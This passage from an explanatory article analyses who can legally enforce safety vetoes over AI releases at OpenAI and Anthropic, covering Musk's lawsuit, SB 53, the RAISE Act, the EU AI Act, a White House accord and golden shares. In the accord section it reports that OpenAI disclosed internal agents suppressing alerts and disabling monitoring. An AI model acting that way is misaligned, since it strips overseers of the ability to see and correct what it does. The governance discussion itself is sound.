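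The jury found in May that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Musk had to bring the trust claim within three years of when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and he sued in August 2024. Musk said he would appeal. If he won the appeal, the court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

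The verdict therefore doesn't settle the main question of whether OpenAI broke a binding promise about its mission. It also doesn't address the safety committee's approval right, because the trial concerned older events. Musk's deadline doesn't apply to California's attorney general, who generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

A private plaintiff cannot easily force an attorney general to join a lawsuit. Musk tried to make Bonta a party to his case, but in early 2025 Bonta asked to be dismissed, arguing partly that the Constitution protects states from being sued in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

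Private enforcers often have their own interests. Musk owned a competing AI company and would have gained from OpenAI's troubles whether or not its mission was at risk. That doesn't make his claims false, and a rival may be one of the few people with enough money and determination to bring such a case. But such conflicts of interest help explain why the law generally doesn't let people sue a charity just because they care about it.

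### What stockholders and Anthropic's trustees can do

A stockholder needs a far larger stake to sue over a PBC's balancing duty at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Anthropic is listed, so $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price, which a charity could afford. OpenAI is unlisted, so it takes 2% of the company. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake of about 26% at close to $200 billion, which makes 2% worth roughly $15 billion.

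A charity that wanted to police Anthropic would probably need to buy its shares before the disputed decision, because a stockholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the decision was made. The charity could then ask to inspect board minutes and similar records. If the minutes showed that the directors had never discussed a serious warning, the charity might have a case, but evidence of a careful discussion would usually defeat the claim.

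Anthropic's trustees are better placed to enforce their own rights. If the company refused to seat a director they had elected, they could use a special procedure in Delaware's Court of Chancery to settle who is validly on the board. They could also sue for information they are entitled to. But they have no veto over releases, and the trust's one share is too small a holding to sue over the balancing duty.

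If Anthropic ignored the trustees' rights and the trustees did nothing, it would be up to the company or its long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust agreement, under the terms that Morley and colleagues described. Anthropic would be unlikely to sue the trustees for not enforcing their rights against it, and the stockholders may have been happy with the outcome. Anthropic also set up the trust under Delaware's statute for purpose trusts, which lets the trust agreement name its enforcers. An attorney general would have a much less obvious basis for intervening than at OpenAI.

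### What the AI safety laws require

None of the four main laws requires an independent body inside the developer that can stop a release.

| Law | What it asks of a large developer's governance | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and describe the internal governance that supports it | The attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
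| Illinois' SB 315 | A similar framework, with outside audits | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks of powerful models | The European Commission, which can fine the developer or restrict the model |

SB 53 could still strengthen a veto that a company has already created. If a developer commits in its framework to release no model without the safety committee's approval, ignoring the committee breaks state law as well as the company's own rules. The developer can later delete that commitment, but it has to publish the change and its reasons. The law also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, so an engineer could tell the state that the company ignored the committee's refusal. An outside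 director is not an employee and probably would not get the same protection.

A company has good reason to promise as little as possible in a document that the state can enforce. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the Preparedness Framework's rule about stopping further development of a model with critical capabilities. It also applies largely to models that customers use, whereas the July attack came from internal tests.

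Even a published rule can be hard to enforce if the company decides what it means. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore violating SB 53, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, which OpenAI said it needed only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

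New York considered a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let the state challenge a dangerous release directly, without relying on the developer's framework or committee, although courts would have had to decide what counted as unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

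Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the European market. It can act without the owners' consent, but it cannot stop a release in the United States, and it would usually step in after a model was already available. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, companies are expected to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, for example to a board committee, but they do not have to give that committee a veto.

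Regulators can also use older laws. The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories over dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, which might include telling customers that a safety committee could halt any release and then secretly ignoring the committee.

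### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, it is a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles" under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". It also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee.

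Nobody can enforce a safety veto in court. NDTV Profit quoted Trump calling the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it. The accord's commitments also fall short of a veto, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures but has no power over a release. A board could give that power to one of its committees, but at Meta and SpaceX the controlling stockholder chooses the board.

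Several signatories could meet much of the accord without changing anything. Anthropic already had a board committee for safety and risk, and OpenAI's nonprofit had its Safety and Security Committee. No signatory is publicly known to have responded to the accord by giving a committee the power to stop a release, or to have named its auditor. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Good internal controls should lead a company to find and publish such failures, but OpenAI was already disclosing incidents before it signed, so the accord may not have prompted this disclosure.

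The accord may help pass a law later, because companies that have publicly agreed they need an auditor and a board committee will find it harder to call the same requirements unreasonable in a bill. But they could also cite the accord as proof that no bill is necessary.

### Publishing who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smaller first step that a laboratory could take alone. The laboratory would say publicly who inside the company can stop a system, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. It should also say so if it has never stopped anything. Each answer would need a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping power that the company has used or tested under independent observation.

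The company would also record each major decision before acting on it, including who objected and who decided. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary that left out the objectors' names. If a manager released a model despite a serious warning, the summary would name the manager.

For the two delays that OpenAI's committee formally requested, such a record would show who objected to what and whether the company changed the model as a result. According to the paper, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops, since a good objection often works before anyone has to use a veto.

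Publication would not enforce anything by itself, as the paper acknowledges. The paper describes it as the first of three steps, followed by a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a system, and then by law. But a public record would help existing enforcers. Attorneys general would know which decision to ask about, and a false entry could support a claim that the company had deceived the public. California's current case includes a claim of this kind.

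Under the proposal, a laboratory that writes its own record can leave out awkward decisions unless the supervisor can see internal messages and test results. Publishing names may also make managers defensive. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and suggests judging decisions by whether they were reasonable at the time, whatever the outcome.

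Its historical argument is also less reassuring than it sounds. The paper studied fifty older safeguards, such as referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But the safeguards that are well known today are the ones that lasted, so we can learn little from them about how many first steps failed. Anthropic's pledge to pause, for example, was a first step that the company abandoned in less than three years.

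### A golden share for the government

A government could hold the veto itself through a golden share. This would solve several enforcement problems, since a state has lawyers, can afford to sue and doesn't depend on the company for income as an employee or supplier does. But the government could fail to use the power, or use it for something other than safety.

The United States obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production abroad or cut promised investments, among other things. The government can also appoint a director. While Trump is president, he or someone he chooses exercises the veto. It then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

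The share seems to have changed a decision within three months. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. After the Commerce Secretary warned that Trump would use the veto, the company kept the plant running, and the government did not have to issue a formal refusal or go to court.

This is encouraging evidence that a state veto can bind an owner, since Nippon Steel held all the ordinary shares. It is less encouraging about how a state would use its veto, because the decision had obvious political value in a region that depended on the plant, and nobody had to show that processing slabs there served national security. An AI developer could face similar pressure over where it builds data centres or which political questions its chatbot answers.

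In China, state-backed investors hold small stakes, often 1%, in parts of major internet companies. At ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, such a stake came with one of three board seats. These special management shares let the state see inside the company and influence what it publishes, far beyond what 1% would normally buy. Outsiders rarely learn when the state's director has objected, so they cannot tell whether the power prevented harm or suppressed criticism.

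A golden share in an AI company could limit this risk by covering only a few decisions, such as releasing a model that had failed a defined test of whether it could help someone with biological weapons. The government would have to publish its reasons for each veto, and the company could ask a court to review them. But a narrow veto would not cover dangers that nobody had listed, and courts tend to defer to governments on national security.

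Governments can also stop an AI company without owning any of it. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Mythos and Fable 5 systems on national security grounds, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*. A general law can apply to every developer, whereas a golden share binds only the company that issues it. The share's main advantage is that it can require the company to get consent before it acts.

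OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain asked whether OpenAI's contribution would come from the Foundation's stake. An ordinary 5% stake would give the government no power to block a new model, and its share of the profits might make officials less willing to delay a release.

A government may want a risky model even if it has no financial stake in the developer. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies are potential customers, and Trump has opposed slowing AI development. If the government held the only veto, it could let the developer release a dangerous system in return for early military access, and the developer's safety staff would have nobody left to appeal to. If a golden share supplements an independent committee's veto instead of replacing it, the committee can still block a release that the government has approved.
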